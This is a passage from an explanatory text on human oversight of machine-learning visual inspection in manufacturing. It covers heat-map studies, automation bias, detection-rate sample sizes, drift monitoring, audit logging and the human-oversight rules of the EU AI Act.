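This gap could be due to chance. The network made only five errors, so one X-ray with an unusually persuasive map could have changed the figure a lot. A gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten if every judgment were independent, but judgments of the same five images are not. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the gap.

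If the difference is real, it may come from how easily people can check the advice. A worker can see that a capacitor is missing by looking at the faultless board, but a faint shadow on a lung stays doubtful even after the heat map marks it. The heat maps also differed. The factory map showed the comparison that produced the score, while Grad-CAM estimates afterwards which parts of the image influenced the network's output and can mark the wrong place. The type of error doesn't explain the difference, because both systems made three false alarms and missed two defects or lesions.

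Senoner and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM maps with those from two other methods on the eight X-rays in which the network reported a lesion, and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. But the methods could agree without identifying what the network used, and nobody tested this by deleting the marked regions. The two experiments also differed in the people, the images and the algorithm, so we cannot tell which of these differences mattered.

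### Do other experiments agree?

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience with circuit boards. The heat map raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, almost as much as among the workers. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on knowing the product. But the boards, scores and maps were the same, so the repeat didn't test whether this holds for other products or algorithms.

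Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* that visual explanations helped visitors to an art festival make better decisions in a mushroom-picking task. This confirmed their earlier online study.

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2024 review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that the maps can improve people's performance but quite often have no effect or even do harm. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when the task was about the AI. Inspectors have to judge the image, so the Siemens result looks more favourable than is typical.

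### When the highlight is in the wrong place

An average improvement can hide cases in which the explanation does harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) examined such cases separately in a simulated chocolate factory. In the first experiment, 30 people looked at photographs of moulds holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one had a fault, such as a hair, a scratch or an air bubble. They first saw a message stating whether the "AI" had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

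The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real AI, which let them control exactly what went wrong. Each block had 90 moulds.

| Type of trial | Fault in the mould? | Verdict | Red box | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Yes | Faulty | On the fault | 42 |
| Correct rejection | No | Okay | None | 21 |
| Miss | Yes | Okay | None | 9 |
| False alarm | No | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 |
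| Misplaced highlight | Yes | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 |

Overall, the boxes cut errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average decision time from 1.9 seconds to 1.6. Unlike at Siemens, people who had only the verdict also did better than the machine, which was wrong about 18 of the 90 moulds (20%). This machine was poor, and whether people given opaque advice do worse than the machine depends on how good the machine is.

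When the box was misplaced, people made more errors than they did without it. The machine had correctly judged these moulds faulty, but a person who checks the box and finds a perfect bar may conclude that it raised a false alarm, and approve the mould. A wrong explanation can therefore lead a reviewer to overturn a correct verdict. Eye tracking supported this account, showing that with the boxes, participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, though individuals differed a lot.

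Real heat maps can mark the wrong places, as DenseNet121's did in the wafer audit by Jia and colleagues. A reviewer who used those maps to find the defect would look at a defect-free part of the wafer and might release it. The benefit in the chocolate factory also depended on the mix of trials. Only one mould in ten had a misplaced box, and a less faithful method would have misplaced more.

Müller and colleagues summarise three decades of research, which consistently shows that the more reliable a visual cue usually is, the more people rely on it and the worse they do when it fails. In one study where people searched medical images for tumours, closed circles helped them find tumours inside the circle more than broken circles did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. In mammography, cues improved the results of weaker readers but worsened those of the strongest.

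### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. To measure it, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) therefore had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then again, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The experts judged half the images under time pressure.

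The AI improved the estimates overall, but it led some experts to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The researchers also looked at how far the advice pulled people's estimates. A common measure is the weight of advice, where *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate:

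$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence was greater under time pressure. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

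Moving halfway towards good advice is reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, but people also move towards advice that is wrong. An inspector who must accept or reject a part can't average their judgement with the machine's, so the size of the effect may be different in a factory. The 7% is also uncertain, because every expert worked alone first and with the AI second, and people sometimes change their answers on a second look without any advice. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many reversals were ordinary inconsistency.

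Researchers disagree on how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche found clear evidence of it in some studies and little or none in others, even among systems at the same level of automation. They suggest that differences in tasks and expertise explain many of the contradictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, reports that people with AI did better than people alone in 76 of 87 comparisons, but that frequent false alarms added to reviewers' work. Those comparisons do not show whether people with AI also did better than the AI alone, and the Siemens workers who were given only a score did not.

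The Siemens result also complicates the usual advice to train reviewers to be sceptical. Far more of the workers' errors came from overruling correct scores than from following wrong ones, so a warning against trusting the machine could easily have led to more errors. Reviewers need a way to tell which scores are wrong, and being more suspicious of all of them does not help with that.

### Defects that almost never come

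Defects were common in all the inspection experiments. They appeared in 14% of the images at Siemens and in two-thirds of the chocolate moulds. A Siemens worker saw 28 defective boards within 35 minutes, but a reviewer at the plant where one part in 1,000 is defective would need 28 working days to see as many.

People tend to do worse when there are fewer defects to find, as the glass inspectors in the 1973 study did. The 93% detection rate at Siemens is therefore probably too optimistic for a line where almost everything is good. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of defects may have influenced what their participants expected, but argue that this hardly affects the comparison between two groups that saw the same images. That is a fair defence of the heat map's measured benefit, but the detection rates themselves could still be too high.

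When defects are rare, false alarms also matter more in daily work. If the Siemens error rates for good boards held at the plant with 1,000 parts a day, reviewers with only a score would reject about 48 good parts a day, reviewers with a heat map about 4, and the algorithm about 17. The single defective part would be easy to overlook among them. After weeks in which almost every rejection was a false alarm, a reviewer would have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

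### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

If full review costs too much, the plant can send a person only the parts that the system classifies with low confidence. For this to work, the system's confidence has to be lower when it is wrong, and the person has to judge enough of those parts correctly.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions with written questions about facts, long documents and deceptive behaviour. It compared GPT-5-mini, a small language model, with more than 420 online participants. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Using the confidence of both the AI and the participants to decide which questions went to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

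The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The actual routing achieved little of that possible gain because the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. This help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test set. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct but showed no significant improvement where the suggestions were wrong, so they were mostly adopting good answers rather than catching bad ones.

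These people were not experts, and the questions had no images, so the percentages don't apply to inspectors who know their product. The condition about confidence still applies, but image networks often don't meet it. Dong and colleagues' confidence check missed most of the false accepts, and the stricter one in *RobustDefect-LLM* sent most images to a person. A system that is confidently wrong, such as one that relies on a shortcut, would not refer its errors to a person.

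### Losing the skill to check

To overrule a system, a reviewer needs knowledge that does not come from it. Inspectors who learned by judging every part have that knowledge. If they later see only the parts the system rejects, or start every judgment from its score and a coloured patch, they get less practice at searching a whole part and recognising the normal variation among good ones. New employees may never learn these skills.

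The experiments on heat maps and automation bias lasted only one or two sessions, so they cannot show how fast this happens. In the pathology study, though, participants with more experience or more confidence in their own judgment relied less on the AI. If working with a system erodes both, reviewers will rely on it more while becoming less able to notice its errors.

A plant could check for this by having its inspectors judge a fixed set of parts unaided before the system arrives and every few months afterward. A decline would be a warning but not proof, because inspectors may also do worse if their workload has grown, experienced colleagues have left, or they no longer take the test seriously. A comparable group that continued to work without the system would help to separate these causes. Without one, the plant could easily overestimate or underestimate the system's effect.

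Having inspectors regularly check parts unaided would both measure their skill and maintain it. Checking 200 parts a week, at about five seconds each, would take each inspector less than 20 minutes.

### Review after a complaint

The last point at which a person can review a decision is after a complaint. Suppose a car-hire company scans every returned car and uses a learned rule to detect new damage. The company charges the customer automatically, and an employee looks at the photographs only if the customer objects. Of 1,000 cars, the system flags 30, six of them wrongly. Two of those six customers complain and get their money back, and the other four pay for damage they did not cause.

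The company's records now show two errors in 30 charges, when the true number is six. They also leave out the cars whose damage the scanner missed, because no customer complains about not having to pay. Factory records have the opposite bias. Buyers complain about defective parts, so false accepts are discovered after they have done harm, but nobody complains when a good part is scrapped.

Three separate decisions could be at fault in such a dispute, though customers may blame the algorithm for all of them. The first is to use a rule that nobody can read, which prevents the company from explaining why the system took a mark for new damage. That may matter little here, because photographs from before and after the hire can show whether the scuff is new. The second is to charge before anyone has looked. A written rule that confused dirt with scratches would have done the same harm, and the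 remedy would take an employee half an hour, at a minute for each of the 30 flagged cars. The third is how much to charge. If the company charges several hundred dollars for a coin-sized scuff, it would do so even with a perfectly accurate and readable scanner, and neither heat maps nor human reviewers would change the bill.

The same distinction applies when a factory ships defective parts. The cause may be a threshold set too high, an ageing lamp, wrong labels, or the lack of any check on accepted parts, all of which can also occur with a written rule. Investigators do not appear to have traced any publicly known factory failure to an unreadable rule. This is weak reassurance, because nobody investigates a false accept that goes unnoticed, and manufacturers have little reason to publish the failures they do find. An engineer who suspected the learned rule would also have trouble proving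 it was at fault, since she could not read it.

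## Testing and monitoring a rule that cannot be read

An engineer who cannot read a learned rule can still count the defects it misses and the good parts it rejects, and decide from those counts whether to use it. The aerospace industry already tests human inspectors this way. Nobody can read the rule in an inspector's head, so the industry gives inspectors hardware with known cracks and counts how many they find, as ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains. This is difficult because the test needs many parts, and they have to be the right ones.

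### How many defects a test needs

The false-reject rate is cheap to measure because good parts are plentiful. The miss rate takes defective parts. If a system misses a share *m* of defects independently of one another, its chance of catching all *n* defects in a test is $(1-m)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the plant needs a test that a system missing exactly 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

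$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

The system therefore has to catch all 299 defective samples. A line that makes one defective part a day takes about ten months to produce that many.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Samples needed if it misses none | Samples needed if it misses one | Time to collect the smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 | 1 month |
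| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 | 2 months |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 | 10 months |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 8 years |

The first row is the aerospace test. An inspector who finds all 29 cracks passes. One who misses a single crack may be tested on 17 more, and passes by finding all of those. ASTM treats both results as giving 95% confidence, but the second chance makes the procedure more lenient than that, because an inspector whose true detection rate is exactly 90% would pass about 7% of the time.

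*MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)*, a US Army specification, sets a stricter goal but requires weaker proof that equipment meets it. For critical defects, the share of parts that are defective, multiplied by the share of those that the equipment misses, must stay below one in a million. If 0.1% of parts are defective, the equipment may miss no more than one in 1,000 of them. The usual number of test samples is 0.7 divided by the permitted miss rate, here 700, and the equipment must catch them all. Equipment exactly at the permitted limit would pass that test about half the time.

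The test result also depends on how the plant finds its defective samples. If it takes them from the system's own reject bin, the system will catch nearly all of them again. If inspectors collect them by eye, the test set will lack the defects that people overlook.

### What rare defects do to the numbers

Suppose a line makes a million parts, 1,000 of them defective, and the system misses 7% of defects and rejects 1% of good parts. It lets 70 defective parts through. It catches the other 930, but also rejects 9,990 good parts, so only about 8.5% of the rejects are defective:

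$$\frac{930}{930 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.085$$

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* reports results for two thresholds on images of package seals. Its rates are consistent with a test set of 180 defective and 180 good items. When the threshold was chosen using labelled defects, 94% of the rejected items were defective. The table applies the paper's error rates to the million parts.

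| Error rates | Defective parts that pass | Good parts rejected | Share of rejects that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 | 9,990 | 8.5% |
| Seal detector, threshold from labelled defects | 78 | 61,050 | 1.5% |
| Seal detector, threshold from good items only | 17 | 177,600 | 0.6% |

At the same threshold, the detector's precision (the share of rejected parts that are defective) falls from 94% in the test to 1.5% on the line, because half the test items were defective and only one part in 1,000 on the line is. The stricter threshold catches 61 more defects but rejects about 117,000 more good parts, or roughly 1,900 for each extra defect. For a sterile seal, this is worth doing if a missed leak costs more than 1,900 false rejects, which nobody can determine by looking at the network.

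*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a study by Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo, sets each detector's threshold so that it misses 2% of defective parts, then measures the share of good parts it clears. On VAD, a set of 5,000 images with more than 20 kinds of real production defect, the eight detectors trained without real defects cleared between 1.8% and 27.6% of good parts. Even the best would reject about 72% of good parts. PatchCore had the highest AUROC, 88.0%, but cleared only 16.5%. Some other products were much easier, with up to 82.8% cleared.

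Models with similar AUROC can clear very different shares of good parts at the same miss rate. When Baitieva and colleagues doubled the width and height of PatchCore's input images, its average AUROC on 12 products rose only from 91.6% to 94.1%, but the share of good parts it cleared rose from 40.9% to 60.0%.

### Detection by size

A single miss rate for scratches hides the fact that long ones are easier to find than short ones. Engineers who test aircraft parts for cracks therefore often report the probability of detection as a curve. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook on crack growth, describes this as the alternative to a demonstration at one crack size. A common curve uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ, where *a* is the size of the flaw and μ and σ come from fitting the test results:

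$$\text{POD}(a) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln a - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose engineers test the network that inspects polished steel parts on scratches of many lengths, measured in millimetres, and find μ = 0 and σ = 0.4.

| Scratch length | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 1.67 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rejection | 4% | 50% | 90% | 96% | 99.7% |

No single weight in the network represents the drawing's 2 mm limit, but the plant can now state how the network behaves near that limit. The network rejects 96% of scratches that are just too long and half of the 1 mm scratches, which the drawing allows.

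The method assumes that larger flaws are easier to detect, as AFGROW notes for tests that record only hits and misses. A learned rule can break this assumption. A system whose memory bank contains permitted scratches may miss a 10 mm scratch made up of familiar-looking pieces, even though a smooth curve fitted mostly to short scratches would predict that the system is almost certain to detect it. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* accepts results only if the curve adequately represents the data. Its method is consistent with the Department of Defense's handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which offers guidance but sets no requirements. NASA has a separate guide for cases where fewer than 29 flawed specimens are available, but it covers only methods whose signal depends on the size of the flaw. Engineers would have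 to show that an anomaly score depends on flaw size before using that guide's approach.

Manufacturers also use measurement-system analysis, which checks whether repeated measurements of the same part agree. To test a frozen network this way, someone has to take the part out, put it back and photograph it again each time, because the network will normally give the same answer for the same photograph. If a part passes three times out of ten, its verdict depends on how it happened to lie under the camera.

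### Keeping test parts out of training

Wafers from one production lot tend to resemble each other. If engineers divide the images at random, the network trains on some wafers from a lot and is tested on very similar ones from the same lot. Jia and colleagues avoided this in their wafer audit by putting each lot entirely into the training, validation or test set.

They did not measure how much a random split would have raised their networks' scores, but *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) measures this effect with leukaemia images. Two simple classifiers had AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.916 when images from one patient could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.880 and 0.878 when each patient stayed on one side. Both classifiers used features from a frozen network. The paper suggests, but does not test, that a random split would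 raise a fully trained network's score even more, because such a network can memorise individual patients.

The gap was much larger for used gearbox parts. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* describes 15,588 image patches from only 46 parts, photographed tooth by tooth. With a random split, every fully trained network had an average F1 above 96%. When the test set contained a whole category of component absent from training, the averages were between 63% and 71%. The scores fell partly because a new kind of component is harder than a new lot of a familiar one. But most of the parts were either mainly good or mainly worn, so under the random split a network could do well by recognising which part a patch came from.

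How a plant should split its images between training and testing depends on what it wants to claim. To claim that the model will work on next month's production of the same part, the plant should train on earlier lots and test on later ones. To claim that the model will work on a new product, the plant has to test it on products that were left out of training entirely. The sample sizes above count independent defects, so 299 photographs of one scratched part do not count as 299 trials.

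PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, on AI in medicine manufacturing, applies the same reasoning to physical objects. Under the draft, objects that helped to train the model should not appear in the final test unless the features are independent. Manufacturers should also record how often they have used the test data. A team that tries many versions on the same test data and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. Baitieva and colleagues found that many researchers even use the test images to decide when to stop training. Using separate images for that decision raised the AUROC of a detector called SimpleNet on VAD from 68.4% to 82.5%.

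### Artificial defects

A plant that cannot wait ten months can make defects itself by scratching good parts, leaving out components or contaminating seals. These seeded defects have a known type, size and position, so the plant can use them to plot a detection curve. It can also test the whole line by slipping a marked defective part in among the others and checking whether the machine removes it, provided that someone retrieves the part if it doesn't.

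A scratch that a technician makes with a needle to test the system may not look like one from a worn gripper. Baitieva and colleagues point out that most recent datasets have four or five types of defect, whereas a real product can have more than 20. On VAD, three detectors that train on artificial anomalies, either drawn into images or added to their features, scored between 57.7% and 79.2% AUROC, behind PatchCore's 88.0%. This suggests that artificial defects lack something real ones have, though the evidence is about training on them and applies only indirectly to testing.

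Real defects do not always make a better test. PatchCore scored higher on three of the sets with production defects than on any of the sets with laboratory defects. Baitieva and colleagues think that hundreds of laboratory defects can be more useful than a few real ones photographed from several sides. A plant can check its seeded defects by keeping every real defect it finds and comparing the scores. If real scratches score lower than seeded ones of the same length, the seeded test has overstated the detection rate.

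### Checking accepted parts

Random checks of accepted parts are the only way to estimate how many defects the system misses in actual production, and they need large samples. In the example with a million parts, 70 of the 989,080 accepted parts are defective, or one in about 14,000. An inspector would have to examine about 42,000 accepted parts for a 95% chance of finding at least one defective part among them, which takes 58 hours at five seconds each. If the system failed completely and accepted everything, 3,000 parts would be enough. Random checks can reveal a complete failure within hours, but they will not detect a gradual rise in the miss rate from 7% to 10%.

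The plant learns more from the same hours of checking if it checks, say, one in five of the accepted parts with scores near the threshold and one in 100 of the rest. Each defective part from the first group then counts as five in the estimate of missed defects, and each from the second counts as 100. The standard sampling tables in *MIL-STD-105E* assume a series of lots from a stable process, so they offer less assurance while a lamp is ageing or a supplier is changing.

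### Monitoring medical packaging

Waiting for defects is slow, so many systems monitor the images instead. The seal detector from the threshold table is part of one such system, developed with about 1,200 greyscale photographs of sterile packaging, each 3,008 by 4,110 pixels. Software crops each photograph to the area around the seal, and an autoencoder trained on faultless seals reconstructs the crop. The first part of the system compares the crop with the reconstruction and rejects the package if they differ too much.

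The second part takes the numbers from inside the autoencoder, keeps 500 of them chosen at random, and measures how far this list *e* lies from those of normal packages:

$$D = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. Here μ is the average list for normal packages, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A package at (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. A package at (1, −1) is the same straight-line distance from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4.47 because one feature has risen while the other has fallen.

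Averaging the distance over a lot can reveal changes too small to get any single package rejected. Suppose normal distances average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 24. An ageing lamp that adds 0.5 to every distance changes few verdicts. But the average of 400 independent packages has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the lamp raises it by five standard deviations. The developers propose that staff then look at the reconstructed images and decide whether the product has changed or the model needs retraining.

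The distance was a worse defect detector than the comparison of images. In the paper's test of thresholds, it caught all 180 defective packages but rejected 100 or 123 of the 180 good ones, depending on the threshold (72.2% or 65.8% accuracy). Other parts of the paper give 83.6% and 87.5% for the same method, so the result seems to depend heavily on the configuration. On the zippers in MVTec AD, balanced accuracy was 55%, close to guessing. The developers blame the small number of normal images (240). This is plausible because a covariance matrix for 500 features estimated from 240 examples has no inverse without some correction.

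None of these figures measures drift. The paper recommends using the distance to detect sensor wear and lighting changes, but reports no experiment with either. Baitieva and colleagues provide indirect support. When they added noise, blur, shadows and other disturbances to test images, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and a teacher-student detector's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%. They conclude that most anomaly detectors could serve as drift alarms. A plant should set such an alarm for falling anomaly scores as well as rising ones, since falling scores mean that more parts pass.

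An alarm that monitors the images cannot detect a change in the correct verdict if the images stay the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this limitation for automated decisions in general. If a customer lowers the limit for scratches from 2 mm to 1 mm, the photographs look the same as before, but many verdicts are now wrong. A harmless change, such as a new shade of ink on a label, can also set off the alarm.

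Setting the alarm's threshold is difficult in a factory that is always changing a little. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a method that learns how much successive batches of data normally differ and compares each new batch with that normal variation. But if the plant keeps adding recent batches to the baseline, it can miss a slow drift, as with the worn polishing tool.

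A simpler check is to run the same reference parts, including some with defects close to the limit, through the station at the start of every shift. This tests the lamp, camera, software and threshold together, and the scores will usually change before any verdict does.

### Referring uncertain parts to a person

*Annex 22* suggests that a model with very low confidence in an answer might report "undecided". The plant can then send that part to a person. This works if confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Engineers can check calibration on test images, but the result applies only to similar images.

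A change in the images can raise the model's confidence without adding evidence. Suppose a brighter lamp doubles every feature in the last layer, which doubles the scores. In the earlier training example, the probability of "scratch" would rise from 0.67 to 0.87, and a part that used to go to a reviewer no longer would. Softmax can also assign a high probability to one category for a part that fits none of them, such as the tow hook with an unlisted defect.

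Confidence scores can mislead even without such a change, as they did for most of the missed defects in the study by Dong and colleagues. The gearbox researchers also found confident errors on unfamiliar components, and they did not settle how reliable confidence scores are under such shifts.

Plants can reduce the problem by sending a part to a human reviewer when the network's confidence is low or when the part's image is far from the training images. The second check would catch some of the strange images that receive a high softmax confidence. Neither check catches a defect that the network misses with high confidence in an image close to the training images, so reviewers also have to spend some time on randomly chosen parts.

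### What a log has to hold

When a customer returns a part, an auditor needs more than the version of the system that inspected it to reproduce the verdict.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Part, lot, station and time | To connect the returned part with its verdict |
| Original image, before resizing or cropping | To repeat the whole calculation |
| Camera and lighting settings | To compare the image with those in the test |
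| Versions of the weights, memory bank, image-preparation software and software libraries | To rebuild the system as it was |
| Raw score and the threshold in force | To see how close the decision was |
| Verdict, and what the machine did with the part | To separate a wrong verdict from a rejection mechanism that failed |
| Reviewer's decision, reason, and what the screen showed | To separate the person's error from the system's |
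| Approved changes, with the test results for each version | To find out who accepted which error rates |

Images take up most of the storage space. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* estimates that 500 stations, each taking one 20-megapixel image a minute over two shifts, would produce about 275 terabytes a month. Storing only the 500 features per image would take about 27 gigabytes. But an auditor cannot look for a leak in a list of features, or recalculate a verdict that came from comparing images. A plant could compromise by keeping features for every part, and images for all rejects and a random sample of accepted parts. It then could not reconstruct most false accepts, so for dangerous products it should keep every image at least until complaints become unlikely.

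Engineers can test the log by rerunning 100 old records each month. If the scores differ, the log is missing something that affects the verdict.

### Conditions nobody tested

The test results cover only the parts, defects and lighting used in the test. An engineer can predict how the written rule for scratches will behave in a darker picture, because she knows more pixels will fall below 90. With a learned rule, she has to run it to find out, and she can test only the conditions she thinks of. The detectors that missed far more defects after a change in resizing software had done well on ordinary test images.

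The best reply is to limit the result to the conditions tested. The plant states which products, defect sizes, lamps and software versions the test covered, monitors whether production stays within them, and retests when something changes. *Annex 22* similarly asks manufacturers to consider retesting after any change to the model, the surrounding system or the objects it inspects. Under this approach, the new resizing software would have prompted a test before it reached the line. Human inspectors also meet conditions that their qualification did not cover, and industry accepts this.

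The reply fails for changes that nobody records and defects that nobody has imagined. It also helps little when defects are too rare to fill a test and too dangerous to discover through complaints. A second inspection can help in that case. If two checks each miss fewer than 10% of defects and their errors are independent, together they miss fewer than 1%. Showing that a check misses fewer than 10% takes 29 samples, whereas showing the 1% directly would take 299. For a sterile seal, a camera and a leak test are reasonably close to independent, but two networks trained on the same photographs are not.

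## What the law requires of human oversight

Plants choose how closely people watch a learned rule, but in some industries the law limits that choice. The broadest such law, the European Union's AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. It requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which probably excludes most inspection systems.

### When an inspection system is high-risk

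An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Factory inspection is not on the list, but software that looks for dangerous faults in a gas or water network might fall under the entry on critical infrastructure.

The other route, Article 6(1), depends on product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a "safety component" of one, and if the product must undergo assessment by an independent body.

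The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified in July 2026 that a safety component is a component of a product or AI system that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of quality control, among other things, but Article 6(1b) still covers any of these systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

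A camera that grades scratches on refrigerator doors is therefore outside the class. Its mistakes can at most annoy a customer or waste a good door. The same scratch on a part under heavy load could start a crack, and the exclusion for quality control would then no longer apply. Even so, the system would be in the class only if it were a component of a regulated product, and a camera on a production line usually isn't.

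| System | Part of a regulated product? | Could an error endanger someone? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory camera that grades scratches on refrigerator doors | No | No | Not high-risk |
| Factory camera that checks heart valves for cracks | No, it stays in the factory | Yes | Probably not high-risk, but unsettled |
| Camera that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes, of the machine | Yes | High-risk if the machine needs independent assessment |
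| Software in a lift that detects worn safety parts | Yes, of the lift | Yes | High-risk if the lift needs independent assessment |

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the Act's detailed duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. Those requirements will cover AI that keeps machines safe, like the camera in the third row, but not AI that inspects what the machines produce.

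### The claim about Class III medical devices

The second row of the table matters most for patients. Class III is the EU's highest risk class for medical devices and includes heart valves and pacemakers. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* presents it as settled that the Act classifies deep-learning inspection in the manufacture of these devices as high-risk.

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025), which shares two of that paper's three authors, is more careful. It calls the classification "inferred" and lists it as an assumption, because neither the EU's medical device regulation nor the current standards mention automated inspection. It also assumes that every system it discusses looks for at least one dangerous defect.

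Their inference has a gap because the Act refers to a safety component of a product, whereas they apply Article 6(1) to any AI system that acts as a safety component in the manufacturing process of a device. A camera that inspects pacemakers in the factory is not part of the pacemaker. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission likewise treats a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the regulated product. The camera is also not a medical device itself, since it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone.

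On the present text, the unqualified claim in *Dual-Mode* goes too far, and even the more cautious inference is probably wrong, because both the definition and Article 6(1) require a component of a product. Article 6(1b) does not mention components of a product, so read alone it would cover a system that might pass a cracked heart valve, but it only limits the exclusion just before it. Under the draft guidelines, a safety component can be sold separately from the product, for instance as a remote service, but it must still be a component of that product.

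The draft guidelines' chapter on regulated products has no examples from factory inspection, though one could have settled this question. Its closest examples are software that detects worn safety-related parts, which it treats as a safety function, and quality control of non-safety functions, which it does not. The first involves inspection, but of a product already in use. The chapter dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be legally binding, but authorities are likely to start from them.

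Makers of Class III devices must in any case comply with the EU's device rules, and they generally do so by following ISO 13485, a quality-management standard. According to Zanon Diaz and colleagues, the standard requires objective acceptance criteria for inspection, approved in advance. Manufacturers must also validate inspection software for its intended use, and again after changes. For high-risk inspections, the usual target is 95% confidence that the system catches at least 99% of defects, which is why the test described earlier uses 299 defective samples.

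The requirement for objective criteria is hard to meet with a learned rule, but a manufacturer can still list the unacceptable defects and test the network against that list. The approved document then describes what the network should do, and only the test shows how closely the network follows it.

### Article 14, duty by duty

The oversight duties for high-risk systems will start later than planned. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council postponed the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then, and later units of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if the lamps and materials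 around it have changed. Much will depend on whether retraining on new images counts as a significant change.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses it, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out in five points what the overseer must be able to do.

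The overseer has to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The law doesn't require anyone to understand the rule the system has learned. A plant can document a capacity with a detection curve for scratches of different lengths, and a limitation with a list of untested lamps and materials, without examining the model's weights. But an overseer can only know the limitations that somebody has found. Nobody would have listed improved resizing software as a cause of missed defects before Kauffmann and colleagues tried it.

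The overseer must remain aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This requirement is the oddest of the five and has its own legal literature, discussed below.

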